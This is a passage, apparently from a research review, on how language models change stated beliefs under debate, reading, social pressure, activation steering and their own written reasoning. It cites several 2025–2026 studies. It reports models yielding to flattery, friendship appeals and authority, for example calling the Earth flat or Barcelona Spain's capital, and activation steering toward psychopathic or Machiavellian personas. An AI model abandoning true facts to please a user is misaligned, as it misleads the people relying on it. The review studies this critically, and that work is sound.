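The safety requests complicate this comparison. Claude often refused them, and Geng and colleagues say that this made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request might be harmful. A model that stops answering a suspicious request after a warning has changed its conduct, perhaps sensibly, without necessarily revising a belief about any fact. (Whether a shift on a moral dilemma is a shift in values is a separate question.)

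The measure of action is also coarser than it looks, because it reduces each reply to one of two categories. In the permit dilemma, the model played a city official who could allow the performance, scale it down or stop it. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the reply as supporting or opposing the artists. One reply proposed a tightly limited trial with noise caps, marshals and a strict finishing time, and GPT-5-mini counted it as support. A slightly stricter compromise could have been counted as opposition and registered as a change of behaviour.

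### Eighty thousand words of politics

In the reading task, Geng and colleagues gave the model one of fourteen political texts, cut off at 80,000 words, and asked it to summarise the passages that captured the spirit of the work, without trying to persuade it of anything. The model chose sides on 51 political questions before and after the task. The most quoted result, that Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, is the average over all fourteen texts, although the paper's summary presents it as the effect of reading texts from the opposing side. The results for each text allow a finer breakdown.

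| Model | Answers changed after 7 conservative texts | After 7 progressive texts | All 14 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.5% | 9.3% | 18.4% |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | 27.2% |

(The paper's main table gives GPT-5 13.5%, which its own figures for the individual texts do not support.)

Conservative texts had the larger effect on every model. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' initial progressive leaning, which left more room to move the other way. Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership* each changed 51% of Grok's answers.

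The ratings are consistent with the choices for the conservative texts but raise doubt about the progressive ones. After each of those two works, and after Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, Grok's ratings moved an average of more than 54 points away from its original side. After the progressive texts they moved by about a point at most, although a fifth of its choices had changed. Perhaps those choices concerned issues on which Grok was near the midpoint, where a small shift could change its choice. Or some ratings may have moved away from its original side while others moved further into it, cancelling out in the average.

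Geng and colleagues tested whether a model changes its answers on a topic such as gun control because of what a text says about that topic. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each of ten topics and repeated the experiment. The shifts in answers did not consistently shrink. With the conservative texts, Grok changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 83 to 90% after reading the censored version. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than what it says about the topic. They add that the related sentences alone did not produce the same change, but Grok's results only partly support this. The ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts changed 77% of its answers on their own, and fifty changed 90%.

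So the relevant sentences alone were enough to move Grok most of the way, and so was the rest of the book without them. The mixture theory would predict this if the latent concept is the author's politics, which the model can infer from either a few lines on immigration or two hundred pages on tradition and prudence. The model can then answer every question as such an author would, including questions the book never addresses. This is a sound inference about who might have written the context, but it gives the model no new reason to think that a gun law would work.

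Geng and colleagues also had the models search the web for material about the same works and take notes. Stated positions changed much less, by 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok. The researchers point out that the search software tends to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright, so a long, consistent text never builds up.

### How many answers would have changed anyway

Models answer with some randomness, so a few answers will change even if nothing else does. If a model picks one of two statements with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability

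2 × p × (1 − p)

A model that gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time will give two different answers 18% of the time when asked twice. Several of the averages in the table are no higher than that. Geng and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to ask every question twice with no new context in between. They test whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero, but that share can't be negative, so any randomness will push it above zero.

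In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng responds to the suspicion that the changes are noise. Geng cites the tests' statistical significance, which doesn't help, for the reason just given. Geng's better argument is that the changes have a direction. Models moved towards conservative positions after conservative texts and towards progressive ones after progressive texts, and random variation would not match the politics of the text.

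The quantity 2 × p × (1 − p) is at most 50%, which it reaches only if the model is equally likely to give either answer to every question. GPT-5's 72.7% is well above that limit, and its 54.7% would be hard to reach by chance. However, both figures come from questions on which two models disagreed. Some of those disagreements may have come from chance answers, which would tend to reverse when the question was asked again.

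The figures for action look much more like noise. In the reading task, actions were choices in simulated jobs, such as approving or denying a traveller with missing documents at a border checkpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 23 to 33% of its actions after every one of the fourteen texts, from Machiavelli to a speech by Bernie Sanders, and 18 to 32% after web research, which barely altered what it said. Because the rate hardly depends on what Gemini read, it is probably close to the rate at which Gemini would change its actions without reading anything. Grok, by contrast, changed 59 to 70% of its actions after four of the conservative works and 10 to 23% after the progressive ones. That gap is good evidence that reading affected what Grok did as well as what it said.

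The mismatch that Geng and colleagues report between statements and actions is hard to interpret. In the debates, which persuasion technique was used clearly affected stated positions, but they detected no effect on actions. Argument might not influence whatever governs actions, or a high background rate of random changes might be hiding the differences between techniques.

Repeating a question can also change a model's answer if the earlier answer stays in the context. *From Drift to Coherence* has a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and finds that its beliefs drift over the early answers. The model gets no new evidence between answers, so this drift violates the martingale property. A full set of controls would therefore repeat the question in a new context, with the earlier answer still in context, and after a long text on a neutral subject.

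### Whether any belief is beyond argument

Opinions on gun control differ, so a model that changes sides has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose facts that nobody should be talked out of: Madrid is the capital of Spain, people have landed on the Moon, species evolve, the Earth is not flat, and 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief core if so much else depends on it that giving it up would mean revising a great deal. They distinguish this from certainty, since a person can be quite sure what they had for breakfast even though hardly anything else would change if they were wrong. Madrid's status is the least central of the five facts, and they included it as an example of firm ordinary knowledge.

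Each conversation began with the researcher asserting the opposite of one of these facts and the model correcting it. The researcher then chose among four kinds of pressure according to the model's replies:

- appeals to the relationship, such as telling the model that friends trust each other
- general doubts about whether a model can know anything
- demands that the model apply an earlier concession to the fact in dispute
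- challenges to the way the model was arguing

The conversation stopped when the model endorsed the falsehood or openly withheld judgement. Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

The tested models could be talked into false claims. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o said that the Earth is flat after a researcher pressed them on relying on scientific sources they could not check themselves. Some newer models held out longer and rejected tactics that had worked on their predecessors.

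None of these conversations contained evidence against the fact, so a Bayesian would have kept roughly the same beliefs. Friendship has no bearing on where Spain's government is. The point about unverifiable sources may justify slightly less confidence in everything learned at second hand, but it applies equally to a flat Earth and a round one, so it favours neither.

We can infer little from this result about how firmly a model holds to these facts in a typical conversation. The researchers looked for any conversation path that worked and could adapt to the model's replies. If each of fifty paths had only a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. The researchers also did not compare the five facts with trivial ones under the same pressure, and they acknowledge that core facts may still receive some extra protection. In some cases, the model conceded less than "capitulation"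 suggests. For example, GPT-4o described accepting the claim that the Moon landing was fake as "reasonable" but did not say that the claim was true.

### When to hold and when to yield

A model that never changed its answer would pass the test of core beliefs but could not learn anything new. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether models change their answers only when they should. It uses puzzles in which a program can work out the right response at every turn. Each puzzle contains all the facts needed, so trained knowledge plays no part.

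In one puzzle, the model has a list of possible rules for sets of three numbers and must say which are still possible. Suppose the list includes "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule. These numbers don't ascend and they add up to 12, so the first rule is eliminated and the second remains. If a correction then says that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the first rule becomes possible again and the second is eliminated. A reasoner who had kept only the shortlist could not restore the first rule, so the Bayesian habit of storing the current belief and discarding the data works only if nobody retracts the data. In the other puzzle, the model uses meter readings to narrow down the possible faults in an electrical circuit.

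Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure: changing the shortlist when new evidence is merely redundant, failing to change it properly after a correction, and getting it wrong only when irrelevant remarks accompany the evidence. Qwen2.5 7B failed on 97 to 99% of the items of each kind. The newer Qwen3.5 9B failed on 43 to 47% of redundancy items, 60 to 63% of correction items and 84 to 95% of items with irrelevant remarks. These rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because an item counted as failed if any of several runs failed. A model that failed in a fifth of single runs would fail on 67% of items over five runs. Larger models also failed, and in a smaller trial with irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 made substantial errors.

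The untrained models drifted from the right answer more often when more redundant turns followed the decisive evidence, and they mishandled corrections more often the later those arrived. Instructions to keep track of the valid evidence helped the older model with some tasks but made the newer one worse at several.

Reinforcement learning helped far more. Xu and colleagues rewarded models for shortlists that overlapped with the correct one, and failure rates fell by 70.9% on average. Training on either puzzle also reduced failures on the other, as well as failures involving irrelevant remarks, which the training had never included. For Qwen3.5 9B, training on the number puzzle reduced failures involving irrelevant remarks in that puzzle from 84% to 19%. A model can thus revise its beliefs with its weights fixed, but how well it does so depends on its earlier training.

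### Deference as a rival explanation

In many of these experiments someone wanted the model to change its answer, and it may have done so without revising its beliefs. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and raters often like agreement. The irrelevant remarks in the puzzles isolate this effect because they change the social setting but not the evidence. Claims of authority that contradicted the evidence did the most damage, usually followed by remarks that flattered the model's existing answer. Time pressure and emotional appeals did less. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models over several turns of persuasion about facts, medical questions and social bias, and described the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, as extremely compliant.

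The role that a model occupies matters too. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue, and mark the replies that changed their view. They took 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's mind. When a model played the poster, it found the replies more persuasive than when it judged them as an outside observer. This was true of all eight models. The argument was the same in both cases, so the extra willingness to yield came from playing the person addressed. (The opinion was the poster's, however, and the model may not have shared it.)

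The same study roughly compares how models and people respond to argument. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the posters' own verdicts ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Models and people were both more open to long replies and to replies with links. But people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the humans. People are not a standard of rationality, so these differences alone don't make the models wrong, though a preference for familiar wording is odd if the models are supposed to be learning from the argument.

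Deference explains some of the results better than others. It fits the conversations about friendship and Barcelona very well, since they contained no other reason for the model to change its position. It could also explain part of GPT-5's movement in debates, where its statements changed more than its actions. But Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its statements, and a model that was only being polite should show the opposite pattern. The reading task also had no opponent to please. Grok might have taken the choice of book as a hint about the user's politics, but identifying with the author explains the result at least as well, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

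### One hidden belief behind many answers

A practical way to separate belief from compliance is to ask about the same matter in many different forms. A polite concession changes one sentence, whereas a real change in belief should also change the bets, decisions and ratings that depend on it. Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a statistical test, which produced their finding about 16 prompts and a single hidden number.

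They used three kinds of case with an unknown yes-or-no answer: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For up to 500 cases of each kind, they asked every model for three judgements of probability and thirteen decisions. They then assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, z, and that the chance of deciding "yes" on question j follows

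log-odds of "yes" = aⱼ + bⱼ × log-odds of z

with bⱼ greater than zero. The constants belong to the question and stay the same for every case, so only z can carry information about the particular patient or player. The belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no is its threshold. With a = 5.5 and b = 4, for example, the threshold is about 20%. A model with a belief of 10% would then say yes about 4% of the time, and one with a belief of 30% about 89% of the time.

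To test the assumption, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability judgements alone and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions remained accurate for question types and subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting the constants. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. The weaker models' answers were far less predictable.

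The decision tests also checked whether models treat equivalent wordings of a choice the same way. A model might read that it should act if the probability is above 20%, that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. All three imply a threshold of 20%. The strongest models acted at close to the intended threshold under every wording, but weaker models often had to be more confident before they would take the bet. An experimenter who compared such a model's statement before a debate with its bet afterwards could conclude that the debate had changed its belief when only the wording had changed.

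Smolin and Wilder used the same approach to compare instances of a model. The model wrote several passages of reasoning about each case, and they collected a full set of 16 answers after each passage. Other answers given after the same passage were generally better predictors of an answer, and sometimes much better, than answers given after a different passage about the same case. An instance's reasoning had therefore moved its probabilities and decisions together, as a belief specific to that instance would.

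The model started out uncertain about these questions, and no one was pressing it to change its answer. Geng and colleagues applied pressure, but they took few measurements of each position, and their measurements of actions were noisy. The most informative experiment on debates would combine the two approaches by collecting sixteen answers before the argument and sixteen after it, then checking whether a single number still accounts for them.

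## Measurements of belief inside the network

An assistant that gives sixteen consistent answers after a debate might still be saying what its opponent wants to hear. Researchers try to tell whether its belief has changed by examining the network's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. A revised belief should leave some trace in them.

### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. To build one for truth, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false and record the activation v at one layer. They then look for a vector w and a constant k that make this formula sort the statements correctly:

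log odds of "true" = w·v + k

The product w·v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The vector w defines a direction, and activations further along that direction get higher readings. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of statements. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that the information concerns truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews such objections. One is that a probe might detect which statements people commonly believe, since most of those are also true.

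Activation steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of a vector d to an activation v, giving v + m × d, where m is the steering strength. They often compute d by averaging the activations from texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average from texts that do not. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the source of the activations made large differences to steering success. Activations from the point where a model was about to produce the behaviour worked better than would be predicted from the behaviour's presence in the text alone.

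Suppose activations had only two entries, and a probe used w = (1.5, −1) and k = −0.5. An activation of (2, 1) would then have log odds of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. Steering with d = (1, 0) and m = 1 changes the activation to (3, 1), which raises the log odds to 3 and the probability to 95%. In another context, the activation might be (0, 1), with log odds of −1.5 and a probability of 18%. The same steering raises the log odds to 0 and the probability to 50%. The log odds rise by 1.5 in both contexts, although the probabilities rise by different amounts.

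In Bayes' rule, changing the prior odds multiplies the final odds by the same factor whatever the evidence. If a model's belief in a concept is linear in its activations, steering should have the same effect as changing the prior.

### One equation for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined this idea with the theory that examples in the context act as evidence. They considered one concept at a time, such as a personality, with "anything else" as its only rival. Their equation is

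log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of it. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, so it represents the prior. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they provide, and α sets how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks.

If α = 0, every example adds the same amount to the log odds, as each film review did in the example of reversed labels. Bigelow and colleagues allow for slower growth because earlier studies found that the log loss on the nth example falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, down to some floor. The sum of 1/n^α over N examples grows approximately as N^(1−α).

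The table uses b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so N examples contribute the square root of N. It compares no steering with steering that adds 1 to the log odds.

| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, steering adds 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
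| 36 | 2 | 88% | 3 | 95% |

The tipping point is the number of examples at which the concept becomes as probable as its rival. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, N* is 4², or 16. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers N* to 3², or 9, so it replaces seven examples. In a model that had read no examples, the same steering would have the effect of only one, because the first example also adds 1 to the log odds.

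To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires of 1,000 statements each, which ask whether the model would say a given statement. Each questionnaire describes a persona, a character with typical opinions and conduct. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two cover the views that there are no moral truths and that life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 questions already answered as the persona would answer them, and the researchers then measured the probability of the persona's answer to a new question. "Yes" was that answer for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree could not explain the results. (Whether a model that answers this way has changed its values is a separate matter.)

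The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They then left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the probabilities at the omitted strengths. For Llama, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the correlations for the other two models were about as high. The predicted tipping points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

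The equation also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The equation's correlation was 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the context reassigned the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news. It was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.87, for more ordinary traits that the model already gave a fairly high probability.

### What a close fit can show

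These results are good evidence that the effects of examples and steering on the log odds add together, at least for questionnaires of this kind. Predicting the tipping points is also useful, because a small amount of steering can greatly change how many examples it takes to reach them.

The tests are easier than "held-out data" may suggest. Each prediction was for a persona whose four constants the researchers had already fitted, and in most cases they had also measured slightly weaker and slightly stronger steering. The equation can't predict how many examples a new persona will need. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, since predictions that were all half the true values would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

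The fit also does not establish that the network computes Bayes' rule. The equation is a logistic regression, a standard formula for a probability that depends on several inputs, and statisticians use it for many processes that involve no beliefs. The Bayesian interpretation gives a reason to expect this form, but the assumption that later examples add less comes from measured learning curves. Because the equation has a free constant for that decline, it can fit a model that gives later examples too little weight as easily as one that correctly treats them as partly redundant.

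Dividing the terms into prior and evidence is likewise a matter of interpretation. Only their sum affects the answer, so steering that adds 1 to the log odds has the same effect as one more piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The argument for calling the steering a change of prior is that its effect doesn't depend on the context, but the researchers tested this only with lists of examples that all pointed the same way.

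Averaging could also conceal how an individual instance changes. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random lists of questions and fitted their equation to the average result. If every instance switched abruptly to the persona, but at a different point for each list, the average would still rise in a smooth curve. The fit therefore cannot show whether the model updates gradually or abruptly selects one hypothesis, as GPT-3.5 had seemed to do with coin tosses. The researchers note that their equation fits averages better than raw data, and compare this with groups of people whose average judgement is better than most members' judgement.

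The restriction to two-way concepts also leaves out evidential weight, which is the amount of evidence behind a belief. Log odds fully describe the belief of an observer with two fixed hypotheses and independent evidence, but a belief about a coin's bias also has evidential weight. The fitted equation does imply that instances with the same answer can react differently to new evidence. In the worked example, an unsteered model with 16 examples and a steered one with 9 both give 50%, but the next example would add 0.12 to the log odds of the first and 0.16 to those of the second. Giving the same new examples to instances matched in this way would be a stricter test than another fit to the whole curve.

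Steering also has practical limits. At extreme strengths, the answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples, and the fit covers only 29 of the 33 strengths tried. Steering worked well in only one or a few layers of each model, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. When Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with several examples and scaled them to equal length, those vectors had less effect than one computed from single questions. They have no explanation for this result, which fits poorly with the idea that examples and steering move a model along a single direction.

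### How beliefs move during a story

Lists of persona answers push a belief in one direction, whereas ordinary text can raise it and then lower it. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked such changes in Llama 3.1 8B as it read short synthetic stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10. For each emotion, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reversed when he rescued them.

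The researchers also recorded activations while the model read the story without any question about emotion. Linear probes at the ninth layer predicted the ratings from these activations with a typical error of 0.9 points on the 10-point scale, for stories outside their training data. The model had therefore computed much of what it needed for the rating before it was asked. This makes it less likely that the question produced the answer, which is a concern with any survey of a model's opinions.

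Steering towards an emotion changed the ratings throughout a story. When the researchers steered with the probe's own direction at a single layer, later layers cancelled the change, so they had to steer seven layers at once. Vectors computed from differences between averages worked at a single layer.

Steering the model towards one emotion also affected others. For example, increasing sadness also increased anger and reduced happiness. The researchers had made a map of emotions from the model's ratings, and how close two emotions were on it partly predicted the effect of one on the other (a correlation of 0.65). Distances on this map closely matched the distances between people's ratings of emotion words for pleasantness and intensity.

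This spillover matters for the steering equation because its derivation assumes that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular, so that steering towards one concept doesn't affect the others. An equation with only one concept and its opposite could still fit the sadness ratings well without accounting for the effect on anger.

*Stories in Space* cannot show whether the model updated by the right amount, since there is no correct posterior for how sad a story is. Bigelow and colleagues say the evidence in free text varies too much from sentence to sentence for them to model the updates directly. The ratings also describe the story as a whole rather than, say, what the model infers about a particular character. The study does provide evidence that some judgements change inside the network as it processes a story, and that changing the activations changes those judgements.

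### Why truth might have a direction

Beliefs about facts are a harder case than moods, because a story can make a false statement likely without making it true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth direction arises because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that infers how reliable a text is can better predict its next claim. Reliability would then be a latent concept in the sense of the mixture theory, and the truth direction would record the model's inference about it.

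In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. If one mention in an article was false, the chance that another was false too was about 4.3%, roughly twice the usual rate. (The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, which is only a rough substitute for whether its statements are true.)

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on pairs of artificial facts that were either both correct or both random. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data. A linear separation between true and false appeared only after around 7,500 batches, around the time the networks became less confident of the correct answer when it followed a false statement.

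Llama 3 8B was also sensitive to falsehoods in its context. It was roughly 4.5 times less likely to answer a question about someone's language correctly after two false sentences than after true context. Steering it in the "true" direction raised that probability again. As with Grok and the political books, the drop may be a reasonable prediction of how such a text would continue, but it is no reason to doubt the fact.

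### How earlier sentences move the reading

Schouten and colleagues examined how truth probes respond when earlier sentences bear on a claim, using Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one example, the question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises were that the city is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. On such items, one Llama 2 7B probe that had been trained without premises gave claims presented alone an average probability of 50% of being true. With the premises in the context, the average rose to 78% for claims that followed from them and fell to 24% for claims they contradicted.

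Irrelevant text also moved the readings. For probes trained without premises, replacing a premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence often changed the reading about as much as the real premise did. Training the probes with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Even a change that looks like sensible updating is therefore weak evidence of a revised belief unless the experimenter also measures the effect of irrelevant text.

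An intervention gives better evidence that the direction takes part in the inference. Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of the premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, without changing the text. The probability of claims that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of claims that contradicted them rose. The model's evaluation of a claim therefore depended partly on where the earlier premises lay along the direction.

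Context can also turn the direction that separates true answers from false ones in a model's activations. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed this direction as the difference between the activations just before a true answer and just before a false one. They computed it with and without a relevant document in the context, and measured the angle between the two results, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers, and then either stayed level or rose again. Documents that contradicted the model's trained knowledge produced larger angles than documents that agreed with it.

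Such a rotation affects what a fixed probe can detect. If the difference between true and false turns by an angle θ, the part still along the old direction is proportional to cos θ. At 60 degrees, half the separation remains, and beyond 90 degrees the probe would label true answers false. But Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent relation between the angle and changes in the probabilities of the models' answers, so the angle does not measure how far a belief has moved.

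### When "true" comes to mean something else

A probe's readings can reverse completely during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and trained a probe to tell the factual answers from the false ones. When a user declared "opposite day" and asked for the reverse of every real answer, this first probe soon rated the false answers as more factual. It had apparently learned to pick out whichever answer the instructions called for, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training to make it track the facts under either instruction.

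Even the improved probe reversed on some topics. The researchers replayed a conversation to Gemma as if it had taken part. In it, an assistant was led to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally to call itself a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers to questions about the conversation as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero. On general science questions, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe's readings stayed roughly the same.

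This probe should have shown if Gemma was only agreeing aloud while its activations still marked the claims as false. It found no such mismatch, but that is not enough to conclude that Gemma had come to believe in chakras. In another scripted conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings reversed whenever Gemma switched sides. Neither side's turn contained evidence strong enough to justify a complete reversal each time. Science-fiction stories, which were openly fictional, had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself.

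Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role, and that its activations reorganised to fit that role. If so, the probe detects something like "what this speaker would assert", which matches the facts when the speaker is an ordinary assistant. The evidence supports this account, but it comes from a small number of conversations, some deliberately extreme. The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may not disappear as models grow.

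The same study found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. In the steering equation, this would mean that a, the effect of one unit of steering, had changed sign. The persona questionnaires were unlikely to show such a change, because every example in a list supported the same persona. To describe a conversation that changes the model's role partway through, the equation would need a to depend on the context, and it has no term for that.

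## Experiments on whether written reasoning revises beliefs

A scratchpad contains only what the model wrote, unlike a debate or a political essay, which puts someone else's text into the context. The scratchpad therefore adds no observation of the outside world. A Bayesian changes a belief only when evidence arrives, but models often give different and better answers after reasoning in writing.

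The puzzle arises because Bayes' rule assumes that the reasoner has already worked out everything its beliefs imply, which no real reasoner has done. If you ask someone whether 391 is prime, they might say "probably", then try a few divisions, find that 17 × 23 = 391, and become certain that it is not. They revised their belief by working out a consequence of what they already knew, without observing anything new.

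### Consequences that a model has not worked out

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied when written reasoning helps a language model. One of their examples is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about France name Paris as its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages link France directly to its capital's climate. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can combine two facts it learned separately.

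In general, suppose A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the values of B

Suppose B is 90% likely given A, and C is 90% likely if B is true and 10% likely if B is false. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A model that has never seen A and C together has little basis for estimating that probability directly.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple version of this situation, in which training shows only neighbouring variables in a chain and a penalty pulls all predictions towards uniform. The direct estimate for two distant variables is then exactly uniform, which is 50% here. The penalty pulls the estimates for neighbours only part of the way to uniform, so chaining them always gives a result closer to the truth than the direct estimate. If the penalty moved each neighbour estimate halfway to 50%,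 for example, the chain would give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

They also trained small transformers on samples from ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each sample included only a cluster of nearby variables, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. For those pairs, the transformers' estimates were more accurate when they first generated intermediate variables, even if they chose which variables to generate. Generating irrelevant variables did not help.

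Reasoning gave no advantage when each training sample covered nearly all the variables, or when the clusters grouped variables that had little influence on each other. In the second case, the transformers had learned no reliable steps to chain together, and their answers stayed close to each value's overall frequency. Reasoning was also unnecessary for pairs of variables that had often appeared together, because the direct estimates were already almost perfect.

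### A model's own words as evidence

Those estimates were averages over ten scratchpads. To reason through B, a model has to write down a value for it. In the example, it writes that B is true 90% of the time and then gives C a probability of 90%. The other 10% of the time, it writes that B is false and gives C a probability of 10%. The average is the correct 82%, but no single scratchpad gives that answer, because the model treats its guess about B as an observation. Prystawski and colleagues found that estimates from only a few scratchpads had large errors.

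Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the general danger of a model treating its own choices as evidence in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. But suppose the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

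To avoid it, the model must treat its choice as an intervention, written "do", which is no evidence about anything that came before it:

P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

What the model then finds in the box is still evidence in the ordinary way.

A language model runs a similar risk, because it learned from text by people who often knew something about their subject. Take two equally likely hypotheses, and suppose that a writer says "yes" with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.1 if the second is true. A model with no other information writes "yes" half the time. If it then conditions on that word, its probability for the first hypothesis becomes

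(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The model is now 90% confident, but it has learned nothing, because the "yes" it wrote came from a random draw. It has an 82% chance of writing "yes" again, which would raise its confidence to 98.8%.

The martingale test cannot detect this. Half the scratchpads begin with "yes" and raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other half begin with "no" and lower it to 0.1, so the average stays at 0.5. A related test checks whether the amount a belief moves equals the uncertainty it loses, as it should on average for a Bayesian. The test usually measures movement by the squared change, here 0.4² = 0.16, and uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.09, also by 0.16. The deluded model passes both tests because its updates would be correct if someone else had written the "yes" or "no".

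Checking the model's answers against known ones would expose the problem, since the model would be right only half the time when it was 90% confident. Running the model repeatedly on one question would also expose it, because the model would reach opposite conclusions with equal confidence. Self-delusion may partly explain why, in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a model's belief about a case depended so much on which passage of reasoning it had written.

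The argument applies most directly to a model that only imitates other people's text. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a network to treat its own actions as interventions, so later training could reduce the delusion in assistants. They also note that the delusion matters less when the context reveals what the expert knew.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question many times in a row, and its beliefs drifted for about the first five answers. On a test of common sense, these repeated answers were 50% accurate, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. The beliefs it settled on were therefore less accurate than the one it started with, although the sample sequence of letters in the instruction to keep answering may have caused some of the loss. Accuracy returned to 78% when the context started with five independently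 drawn answers.

### The Martingale Score

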